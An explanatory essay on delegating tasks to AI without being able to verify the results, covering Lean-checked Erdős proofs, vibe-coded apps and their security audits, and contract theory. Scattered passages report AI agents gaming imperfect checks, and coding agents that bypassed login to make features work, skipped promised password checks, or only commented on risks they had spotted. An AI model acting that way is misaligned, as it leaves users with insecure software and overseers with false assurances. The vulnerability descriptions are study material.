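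A commenter replied that a delegator doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, she can ask for a taller one instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, if she asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, she can tell the agent to try again.

This reply works for the halting example. The delegator could accept only programs without loops or recursion, and every program she accepted would halt. But this rule would exclude some programs she might want. Suppose she wants a program that searches for a counterexample to some conjecture and stops when it finds one. She cannot know that it halts without knowing that the conjecture is false. She could ask for a version that stops after a million steps, which certainly halts but may stop before it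 reaches the counterexample. Rejecting uncheckable answers is a good policy only if she can check some of the results she wants and the agent can find one of those.

The agent can often help by supplying evidence with the result. Another commenter pointed out that it is easy to multiply two large primes but very hard to recognise, from the product alone, that it has exactly two prime factors. However, whoever made the number can supply the primes. A delegator should therefore ask for both an answer and a reason to believe it, which a Lean proof provides.

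Wentworth's answer was that an agent may be looking for results that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. In that case, asking again just gives it more chances. Even an agent with no such aim causes trouble if the check is imperfect. Suppose a fraction g of its answers are good and always pass, while each bad answer passes with probability e. If the delegator keeps asking until something passes, the probability that she ends up with a bad answer is

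(1 − g)e / (g + (1 − g)e).

If a check misses 5% of bad answers (e = 0.05) and half of all answers are good, the chance that an accepted answer is bad is about 5%. If only one answer in a hundred is good, the chance is 83%. Accepting the first answer that passes therefore works worst on the hardest tasks, where good answers are rare. An agent that learned to exploit the check would also raise e. Lean avoids the problem because, barring bugs in the software, e is zero for the formal statement, so the first proof to pass is correct however rare correct proofs are.

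The commenter also applied the same principle to criticism. Finding a security flaw in a large program may be very hard, but a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so AI systems could help people check the work of other AI systems. Wentworth objected that if people could not recognise some flaws even when shown them, we would mostly not know about those flaws. He suggested that unreliable jury verdicts are indirect evidence of such cases. The commenter answered that this can be tested where the truth eventually comes out, since anyone who claims to have found a security flaw can prove it by breaking in.

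So critics would probably help catch many errors, but a different participant noticed that confirming each reported flaw doesn't establish that there are no others. One example is enough to show that a program has a flaw, but the claim that it has none covers every possible input. Mathematics is unusual because even a claim about infinitely many cases, like Goldbach's conjecture, can have a finite proof that a computer can check. Engineers can sometimes get such proofs for software if they can first say formally what the program should do. Nobody knows what it would look like to prove that a letter is friendly or a business plan is sound.

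### Correct answers to the wrong question

On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 by itself, in Lean. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician active in the Lean community, answered that "before everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right.

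Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős included in two obscure problem collections in 1997. The harder one came from the original 1996 paper, and the proof apparently had no bearing on it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder question in 1997 too and miswritten it, though he admitted there was some evidence against this. The proof was valid and answered a question that Erdős had published. That question was about as hard as a competition problem, and Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried it before.

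Problem 728 was vague rather than too easy. It asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. Read literally, the question is trivial, because when a = n both expressions equal n! b!, so the division always works and the gap is b, which can be as large as anyone likes. The question becomes interesting only with an added restriction, such as requiring both a and b to be smaller than n by some fixed percentage.

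Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts how people settled on the intended reading. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a proof he had obtained by passing an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro to Aristotle. Members of Bloom's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and concluded that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had agreed on, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version. An answer to the wrong question helped the delegators improve their request, just as a first answer helped the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study reword their queries, but it took people who knew the field to see what was wrong with the answer.

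*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), measures how common such misses are. The team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's checker, which works in ordinary language rather than Lean, marked 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and could not give a clear verdict on the other 12.

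| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument was fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 (21%) answered the intended question. Eight of those 13 were already in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

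Most of the 50 misses were avoidable. Bloom's site explains which definitions it uses, but the researchers had not given these to Aletheia, so it often used another valid meaning of a technical term. These requests were underspecified because they omitted what regular readers of the site know. Other misses were harder to prevent because the site or Erdős had made a mistake. For problem 75, which concerns infinite graphs, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that Bloom's site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then noticed that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper, although he had stated it correctly in two others.

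*LeanMarathon* suggests that Lean proofs would close the gap between the 200 candidates and the 13 meaningful answers, while Feng and colleagues write that formal verification cannot help with flawed or misread problem statements. Both are partly right. Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments, which are most of the failures, but it could still have accepted proofs of the 50 unintended statements. Writing a problem in Lean forces someone to choose a definition for every term. This might have prevented many of Aletheia's misreadings, but only if that person knew which definition Erdős intended. The results come from a late-2025 model. Newer systems make fewer errors in their arguments, so errors in the question account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

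### Guarding the statement

Mathematicians have responded by testing the request as well as the answer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open collection of conjectures in Lean, classifies bad formal statements by the source of the error. The translator may have misread a clear problem, or the original problem may have lacked detail, as in problem 728, or been wrong, as in problem 75. A Lean expert who does not know the field can usually fix a mistranslation but will find the other two kinds of error harder.

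The collection's maintainers also run AI systems on the statements from time to time. A system may solve a conjecture, or it may expose a faulty statement, which the maintainers then revise. An agent's skill at finding unintended solutions thus helps improve the specification. A surprisingly short proof is a warning sign that the statement may be faulty, as it was for problem 124.

*OpenFrontiers* reports similar checks on 200 formal statements. Automated probes tried to prove or refute each statement with little effort, sometimes with a deliberately wrong answer filled in, and none succeeded. For 50 problems with known solutions, the researchers confirmed that the formal statement was provable with the known answer. Reviews led to repairs of 22 statements, after which 61 of the 200 still had minor problems but none had a serious one. Such tests can show that a statement is not trivially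 true or false, but they are less able to show that it matches what somebody meant, because a wrong statement can be just as difficult as the right one.

Another approach is to choose questions that are hard to misstate. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI on nearly 500 conjectures about integer sequences, which mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations on them. More advanced conjectures depend on long chains of definitions, any of which could be wrong or missing. Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve. In November 2025, Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity, so anyone who wanted a formal proof would have had to write both definitions before they could ask for one.

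### What a solved problem is for

AI has solved major open problems when the problem was stated correctly. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics, and within days people were using related techniques to solve other problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. In August, OpenAI released results on ten more open problems, all with Lean certificates, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) complained that he could not finish a blog post on the subject before the next breakthrough.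 In successive weeks, a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and an AI-assisted solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, had overtaken him.

Many mathematicians nevertheless felt they were not getting what they wanted. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and that mass-producing answers could harm the field. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would spend years discussing, simplifying and teaching. AI companies were rushing to announce solutions, often without a proper write-up or credit to earlier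 work. Students also develop their skills by working on problems, and they lose that benefit if a machine solves the problems first. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because there was no longer any point.

Others thought the declaration described only one kind of mathematician. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argued that some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding to solve problems. He counted himself among the second group and did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true gets what they asked for from a verified proof, even an unreadable one.

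*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) adds two objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, so verified machine proofs give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most but said universities had for decades rewarded people for how many results they published. He thought it strange to create that incentive and then blame machines for producing results so efficiently.

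In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) had already tried to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving. He begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. This can lead to wrong proofs, so he adds that the solutions must be verified. A computer can verify a proof nobody understands, so he adds that the results must be clearly communicated. But an AI system can write a proof so smoothly that hard steps look as easy as routine ones, and readers learn little from it. He therefore adds that the mathematical community must digest and accept the result. His final version, which also ends in a question mark, adds that the result must become part of the standard theory of its field.

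Mathematicians are about as well placed as anyone could be to specify what they want from an AI. They know the subject, can do much of the work themselves and can state requests exactly in mathematical language. Yet they had never needed to state most of Tao's requirements, because progress on one had usually brought progress on the others. Tao thinks AI is especially likely to meet some requirements without the others, since it is good at finding where a measure differs from what it stands for, and AI companies profit from results they can advertise. The remaining requirements may still be met later. People drew new methods from the unit distance proof within days, and Tao expects AI to get better at exposition. But he doubts anyone can automate the slow process by which a community absorbs a result.

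For now, he proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He also proposes that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the proof Price received was incomplete until Lichtman and Tao worked out what it meant and rewrote it.

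## Software for people who cannot program

Price could borrow a precise request, Erdős's problem, but someone who wants an app for her workplace has to describe it herself in ordinary language. An AI system then writes the code, which programmers call *vibe coding*. She runs the result and asks for changes, usually without reading the code. She can recognise much of what she wanted by clicking through the app, but some of what makes software good isn't visible on the screen.

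### A grocery bill

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how beginners' requests fail. It uses 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote in early 2023 for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model now long out of date. Each student had taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name and inputs with a few examples of correct results, and described in words what the function should do. The model wrote code from the description without seeing the examples, and the platform then tested the code on those examples. If the code failed, the student could try again.

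One task was to total a grocery bill. For six eggs at 0.99, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50, with 7% sales tax, the correct answer was 15.44. One student told the model to multiply the second and third item in each list, add up the results and multiply by the sales tax plus 1. This gives

(6 × 0.99 + 1 × 1.49 + 2 × 3.50) × 1.07 = 15.4401,

which failed the test. The student then added that any result with more than two decimal places should be shortened to two, and the new code passed. The student surely knew that shops charge whole cents, but had not realised that the model needed to hear it. The other two examples came to whole cents anyway, so only one of the three could have exposed the omission.

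To find out how typical this was, Lucchetti and colleagues examined 303 sequences of attempts on 33 tasks. For each task they listed the facts, or "clues", that a successful prompt tends to contain, and marked which ones each student included. Final prompts with every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one. Harder tasks and weaker students probably account for part of that gap.

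Students and teachers had often blamed vocabulary instead. Lucchetti and colleagues tested this by swapping technical terms in 953 of the prompts and running both versions on two newer models. Replacing the students' informal words with standard terms did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong words did make the results worse, mainly those that mean something else to a programmer, such as "set" for a list or "print" for "return".

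Students who did not know what was missing from their prompts tended to reword what they had already written. Students who looped back to an earlier failure eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who never did. Of the 44 sequences of attempts that escaped such a loop, 33 did so after the student added a clue or more detail about one.

Current models would very likely round a grocery bill without being told to. But users would still have to state any rule that only they know, such as one shop's policy of rounding every bill down. These students also had examples, written by someone who knew the right answers, that showed them when something was missing. Most people who delegate a task don't have that help.

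### Who succeeds, and at what

Non-programmers can get working software by describing what they want to an AI. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who built an app for managing school trips. She wrote the specification in Romanian, had Google's AI Studio produce the app, then tested it and corrected its bugs. The app addressed a problem she and her colleagues had at work, so she was well placed to say what it should do and notice when it didn't.

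Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Expertise was judged by knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The gap by expertise was wider: across all sessions, apparent novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate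 level and above.

The model rated users' expertise partly by how precisely they gave directions and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A session that went well could therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not see what happened to the code afterwards, so a program with an unnoticed flaw could still count as a success.

Non-programmers know that such flaws exist. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split evenly among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups gave similar answers about how fragile AI-written code is and how often it looks right but hides deeper problems. But non-developers were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again, and to give up because they could not understand the code. The only people who said they never checked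 code before using it were non-developers, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. These habits are self-reported, and professionals may exaggerate their diligence.

Most of what the non-developers made was low-stakes. About 65% used vibe coding for hobbies and 28% for work, and they most often made creative projects and small scripts. However, 31% had built web or mobile apps, which often hold other people's data.

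### An app that looks right to its owner

Suppose the owner of a music school asks for an app in which parents log in and see their own child's lessons. She tries it as one parent, then as another, and sees the right lessons each time. Two different programs would pass this test. In one, the web page requests only the lessons of that parent's child, but the database would return any lesson to anyone who sent it a request. In the other, the database checks who sent the request and returns only the lessons that person is allowed to see.

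An attacker can bypass the page and request the whole table using the database's address and a public key, both of which are in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, reported finding this weakness in March 2025 in applications built on Lovable, a platform that turns ordinary-language descriptions into web apps. (CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued security flaws.) Palmer (2025) added in a technical overview, *CVE-2025-48757*, that the public key, which should carry no special privileges, could be enough to read personal data and login credentials, and in some projects to write false data.

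The missing protection is *row-level security*, a database feature that limits which rows each user can reach. In the kind of database that many of these apps use, the music school would need roughly this:

```
alter table lessons enable row level security;
create policy "own lessons" on lessons
  for select using (auth.uid() = parent_id);
```

The first line turns the protection on. The rest lets a user read a lesson only if their identity matches that of the parent recorded for it. The flaw exposed more than 170 applications, according to *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025), a database entry from the security firm Positive Technologies.

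*CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Lovable has a point, because only the owner knows who should see what, such as that a concert programme should be public but a child's address should be private. But the owner of the music school had already said that parents should see their own child's lessons. She did not know that the database had to enforce this rule as well as the page, and she could not have found that out from anything she could see.

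### Rules that nobody thought to request

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found similar problems in most of the applications they examined for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI had started from scratch and in which it had written at least 90% of the code. From those live on the internet, they drew a random sample of 200 web applications. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities, many of them duplicates. After AI-assisted filtering, two of the researchers checked each remaining candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, nearly two-thirds of which were of high or critical severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability.

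Deng and colleagues traced 13.5% of the vulnerabilities to the agent losing track of a security requirement. One agent left a note to add a password check later and never did, so anyone who entered a user's email address could log in as that user. In another 23.1% of cases, the agent had put getting something to work ahead of security, for instance by fixing a login error with a route that bypassed the login.

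The remaining 63.4% were failures of knowledge, where the user and agent together did not supply what a safe program needs. Most of these broke what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, such as scrambling passwords before storing them and checking permissions on the server. Users don't state these rules in their requests, and breaking them often makes no visible difference. Violations of hidden rules accounted for 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5% of the total.

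Deng and colleagues did not measure the users' skill, so their audit cannot show that non-programmers' apps are less secure than those that professionals build with the same tools. A professional might well leave the same rules out of a request, expecting a competent agent to follow them. The audit also did not include comparable software written by people.

Professionals are more likely to notice afterwards that something is missing. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. Three of the 13 were working outside their own field and let the agent lead, without necessarily reading all its code. Even so, they closely monitored its decisions and the program's output, and they knew from general experience which decisions to question. Two of them refused outside software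 packages that the agent proposed.

Tests of whether a feature works will not reveal these flaws either. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 186 features that human programmers had once written insecurely and later repaired. They had AI agents write each feature from scratch, then tested separately whether it worked and whether it was secure. The agent with the most working features wrote working code for 57.0% of the 186, but only 11.8% were both working and secure, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

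In one of these solutions, a function for checking passwords in the web framework Django always gave the right answer, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password instead of taking as long as a normal check. An attacker could learn which usernames existed by timing the responses. The site's owner could test the login page repeatedly without noticing the flaw.

Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already got wrong, so the proportion would be lower for ordinary work. The models they used date from 2025.

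### Trying, testing and proving

The simplest way to check a program is to use it, and this catches many problems. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems each build four web apps and then extend them, and found 23 failures. Some were obvious, such as an image gallery that opened the wrong picture. Others appeared only after a particular step, as in a gallery that stored a user's favourites by their position on the page, so that reloading turned different pictures into favourites. As an illustration, Vir and colleagues also describe a shopping app that displays "Discount applied!" when the user enters a valid code but leaves the total unchanged.

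New requests can also undo old ones. All three systems had followed a rule limiting each speaker to one slot in a timetable. When a later prompt allowed several speakers in one slot, all three dropped the earlier rule. A user would miss this if she tested only the new feature, so she would need to recheck everything after each change.

FlowCheck is a tool for stating such expectations once and checking them automatically. The user clicks on parts of the app to say, for example, that pressing a button must always update the number of items in the cart. The tool writes this as

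P(cart count is updated | button is pressed) = 1

and examines every path through the code that the button can trigger, whereas pressing the button tests only one. It caught all 30 faults that Vir and colleagues had planted, compared with 26 for the best AI model they asked to look for bugs. But the tool could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures that had arisen by themselves, and it checks only what someone has thought to ask for.

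Programmers usually state expectations as tests, which pair an input with the correct output. The accountant can write good tests because she knows what the books should show. If she has an agent write them from the existing code, the tests may copy the code's mistakes. Tests for the first grocery program would then list 15.4401 as the correct output, and the program would pass. Vir and colleagues note that several automatic test generators have this weakness. A program can also pass good tests without doing the job. Some of the students' incomplete prompts succeeded only because they contained the answers to the examples.

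A formal specification covers every input instead of a few. Dafny, for example, is a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets stated conditions. The conditions can still be too weak. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but whose only condition is that the result is at least a. A program that always returned a would satisfy it. Experts also write faulty specifications. An earlier analysis of one published collection found that 10% of the expert-written specifications were wrong, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

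How hard it is to write a formal specification depends on the program. A common objection is that it is about as hard as writing the program itself, so people who cannot do one cannot do the other. But a sorting program needs only two conditions: the output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the items that went in. (Without the second, a program could return an empty list.) The music school's app cannot be specified so briefly, because most of its behaviour consists of particular choices about lessons, fees and cancellations. But its access rule takes only a few lines and covers every request that anyone could send to the database. Some requirements that people cannot check by clicking through an app can therefore be stated formally with little effort, although someone still has to know that the app needs them.

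Zeng and colleagues propose that the agent write both the program and its specification, prove that each implies the other, and translate the specification into ordinary language for the user to confirm. The proof would expose the weak condition on the larger of two numbers, because that condition allows many results the program would never return. If the program and specification shared a mistake, the proof would not expose it, and the user would have to find it in the translation. She would probably spot a wrong cancellation fee, but might not notice that an access rule was missing if she had never heard of it. The best model in Zeng and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed on every problem, but newer systems have produced long Lean proofs and would probably do much better.

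### Professional defaults

Deng and colleagues tested what it takes to get a coding agent to follow security rules that the user doesn't mention. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities from their audit, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline was a short, non-expert prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Every other condition changed one thing, and no prompt named the relevant security rule. Each figure below comes from 210 runs.

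| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Asking for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Giving the agent a security-hardening guide | 11.9% |
| Asking for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Using a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Using a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Giving detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

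Anyone can ask for production-ready code without knowing what that involves. For hidden security rules, doing so cut the rate from 24.2% to 6.1%. The model could evidently apply many of the rules, but did so only when something in the request called for a professional standard. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk, and often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. The user's lack of knowledge mattered less in those runs than the agent's failure to act on a risk it had identified.

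Detailed technical instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them more literally and used less judgement. The computer-shop customers who brought a wrong diagnosis had a similar experience. The researchers deliberately left the missing rule out of the instructions, but a security expert would presumably have included it. The result therefore applies mainly to people who copy technical language they do not understand.

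Zhao and colleagues had less success with advice about security. Telling their agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not contradict each other, but a good result from one prompt may not carry over to other work.

Even a large improvement can leave an application exposed, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Among the audited applications with any vulnerability, the median number was six. If an app has six places where such a flaw could arise independently, the chance of at least one is about 83% at the baseline rate and still about 50% at 11.0%. These rates may be too high for a typical feature, because the replayed flaws had already occurred.

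Deng and colleagues recommend building the recurring rules into the agent's software as automatic checks and blocking a release until the agent has dealt with any risk it has detected. This would move the work from the owner to the company that supplies the agent, which is much better placed to do it. The approach is feasible because nearly every app that stores passwords needs to protect them in the same way.

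Defaults are less useful for requirements that differ from one customer to the next. If a pupil's parents are divorced, the music school has to decide whether both can see her lessons and whether either can cancel them. The owner may never have considered this, but could probably answer if the agent asked.

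## Assistants that ask before they act

The music school owner does not need to think of divorced parents before she orders her app, because she can leave that rule open until the agent asks about it. *Preference elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking questions, offering choices or watching what they do. It is the main alternative to writing a complete request and requires less foresight from the delegator, but she still has to be able to answer the agent's questions.

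### Contracts that leave the task open

Economists studied open-ended requests long before anyone made them to AI. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares a sales contract, which fixes the task in advance, with an employment contract, in which the employer buys the right to choose the task later, within limits.

Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012) turned this comparison into a laboratory game in *Use and Abuse of Authority*. A worker can do one of three tasks, and the value of each depends on which of two equally likely situations arises after the employer and worker sign a contract. The table gives their combined gain.

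| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 160 | 40 | 60 |
| Situation 2 | 30 | 160 | 100 |
| Average | 95 | 100 | 80 |

If the contract must fix the task in advance, task 2 is best, with an average gain of 100. An employer who can wait will choose task 1 in the first situation and task 2 in the second, and gain 160 every time. The right to decide later is therefore worth 60, but only if the employer can tell which situation has arisen. An employer who cannot tell, and chooses between tasks 1 and 2 by tossing a coin, gains 97.5 on average, slightly less than the 100 from fixing task 2 at the start.

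Human workers are wary of giving employers this right. Task 3 earns the employer 30 more than the efficient task but costs the worker far more. Employers nearly always announced that they would not demand it, but when they dealt with strangers they demanded it about half the time. The share of employment contracts settled at about 40% among strangers, compared with over 80% when players could recognise each other from earlier rounds. An AI agent doesn't insist on protection against such demands, so leaving a request open should be easier with AI. The delegator's main problem is whether she will know enough to decide when the time comes.

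An employer usually has some idea of which tasks might come up. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) considered people who cannot describe the possibilities in advance at all, and showed that this may not leave them worse off. They ultimately care only about payoffs, so they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

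Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a procedure for trading a product that neither buyer nor seller can describe before it is developed. Once the product exists, the buyer announces what it is worth to her. The price rises with her announcement, so she is tempted to understate the value. Suppose it is worth 100 to her and she says 60. If the seller challenges her, she pays a fine and chooses between buying at 80 and not buying. She would refuse if the product were worth only 60 to her, but since it is worth 100, she gains 20 by buying, which exposes the lie. A seller whose challenge fails pays twice the fine, which deters false accusations. The buyer therefore does best to tell the truth, and the seller earns more for a better product, even though neither could say beforehand what would make it better.

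The result depends on assumptions that a delegator who doesn't understand the work may not meet.

| Assumption | Does the ignorant delegator meet it? |
|---|---|
| Both sides can put probabilities on their future payoffs | Not if she has never conceived of some of the ways it could go wrong |
| Both start from the same probabilities | Rarely, though Maskin and Tirole conjecture that the result survives without this |
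| Both learn afterwards what situation they are in | Not for a credence good |
| An outsider can verify afterwards which actions are feasible | Sometimes, if she can get an independent expert |
| They can commit not to renegotiate, or they dislike risk | Her ignorance makes no difference |

The third assumption causes the most trouble, because the procedure catches lies but not honest mistakes. A buyer who mistakenly believes the product is worth 60 will say 60 and then turn it down at 80, so the seller's challenge fails. Maskin conceded that the first assumption, that people can forecast their payoffs, may be too much to expect of real people.

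Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that being unable to describe the future does no extra harm, and other obstacles to a good contract remain. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which gaps in contracts do cause harm. According to Maskin, their argument relies on the parties being unable to commit to not renegotiating.

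Leaving details open also requires time to settle them later. MacLeod (2000), in *Complexity and Contract*, gives the example of firefighters, who cannot renegotiate with the city in the middle of a blaze. Gaps in a contract matter most when the agent has to respond before anyone can discuss what to do. The number of situations to plan for grows exponentially with the number of tasks, just as twenty yes-or-no matters can combine in more than a million ways. An AI agent that works while its user sleeps is in a similar position, unless it can pause without doing harm.

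### The vase in the robot's path

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied research on incomplete contracts to the rewards that developers use to train AI. People who write contracts and people who design rewards both overlook some things and leave others out to save effort. Courts cannot verify some contract terms, just as developers cannot implement some rewards with known training methods. Both groups may also plan to revise their work once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

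Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrated this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover with an equally incomplete contract walks around the vase, because law and custom supply the missing term and she knows she may have to pay for the vase or lose her job. They conjectured that AI would also need to draw on such outside norms. A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred.

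Today's language models know a great deal about what people want but leave unstated, such as that a robot shouldn't break a vase while doing a chore. The security rules that coding agents follow when someone asks for production-ready code are also implied terms of the request. Questions are most useful when these expectations don't settle the matter, such as which of two divorced parents may cancel a lesson.

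The economics of contracts also suggests that a principal can benefit from ignorance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent puts less effort into learning about a situation if a well-informed principal might overrule its decision. A principal who stays uninformed can credibly promise not to interfere. This helps her only if the agent's aims are close enough to her own, which she may be unable to judge.

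### What a question is worth

An agent that asks about everything is of little use, so it needs a way to choose its questions. One method starts with a probability distribution over what the delegator might want. The *value of information* of a question is how much better the agent expects to do if it hears the answer before acting:

V(q) = Σₐ P(a) · maxₓ E[U(x) | a] − maxₓ E[U(x)] − c(q)

Here U(x) is the value of result x to the delegator, a runs over the possible answers to question q, and c(q) is the value lost by asking it. The first term is the agent's expected value if it picks the best option after each answer, and the second is its expected value if it acts now. The agent asks the question with the highest value, if that value is above zero.

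Suppose the agent must choose between letting either parent cancel a lesson and letting only the parent who booked it cancel. It assigns a 70% probability to the owner wanting the first rule. The right rule is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the first rule, which has an expected value of 7. If the owner's answer is always right, asking raises the expected value to 10, so the question is worth 3 before subtracting the time and effort of asking.

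Now suppose her answer is right only with probability r, whichever rule she would want. She may say "either parent" and regret it when a father cancels his daughter's lessons to annoy her mother. Following her answer has an expected value of 10r, and ignoring it has an expected value of 7. If she answers at least as well as a coin toss, r is at least one half.

| How often her answer is right | Expected value if the agent can ask | Value of the question |
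|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 |
| 80% | 8 | 1 |
| 70% | 7 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 |

At 50%, her answer is pure noise. It doesn't change the agent's probabilities, so it can't change the agent's best choice, whatever the payoffs or starting probabilities. But in this example the question is already useless at 70%, where her answer carries some information but not enough to change the agent's choice. A well-informed agent therefore gains little from consulting a delegator who knows very little.

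An agent that overrates the user's answers does worse than one that never asks. If it follows those answers when they are right half the time, its expected payoff is 5 instead of 7.

A question's value also depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. If the owner would lose 50 from wrongly letting either parent cancel, the agent's best guess becomes the stricter rule, which has an expected value of 3. A reliable answer would still raise the expected value to 10, so the question is now worth 7. A question is worth nothing if every answer would lead to the same action. *ADEPTS*, a set of design principles from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), recommends that agents ask for clarification whenever uncertainty could change the outcome.

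### Treating a request as evidence

Agents can also learn what people want without asking. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but it usually assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the person and the robot as a team. Both are rewarded according to what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so both gain when the person teaches the robot.

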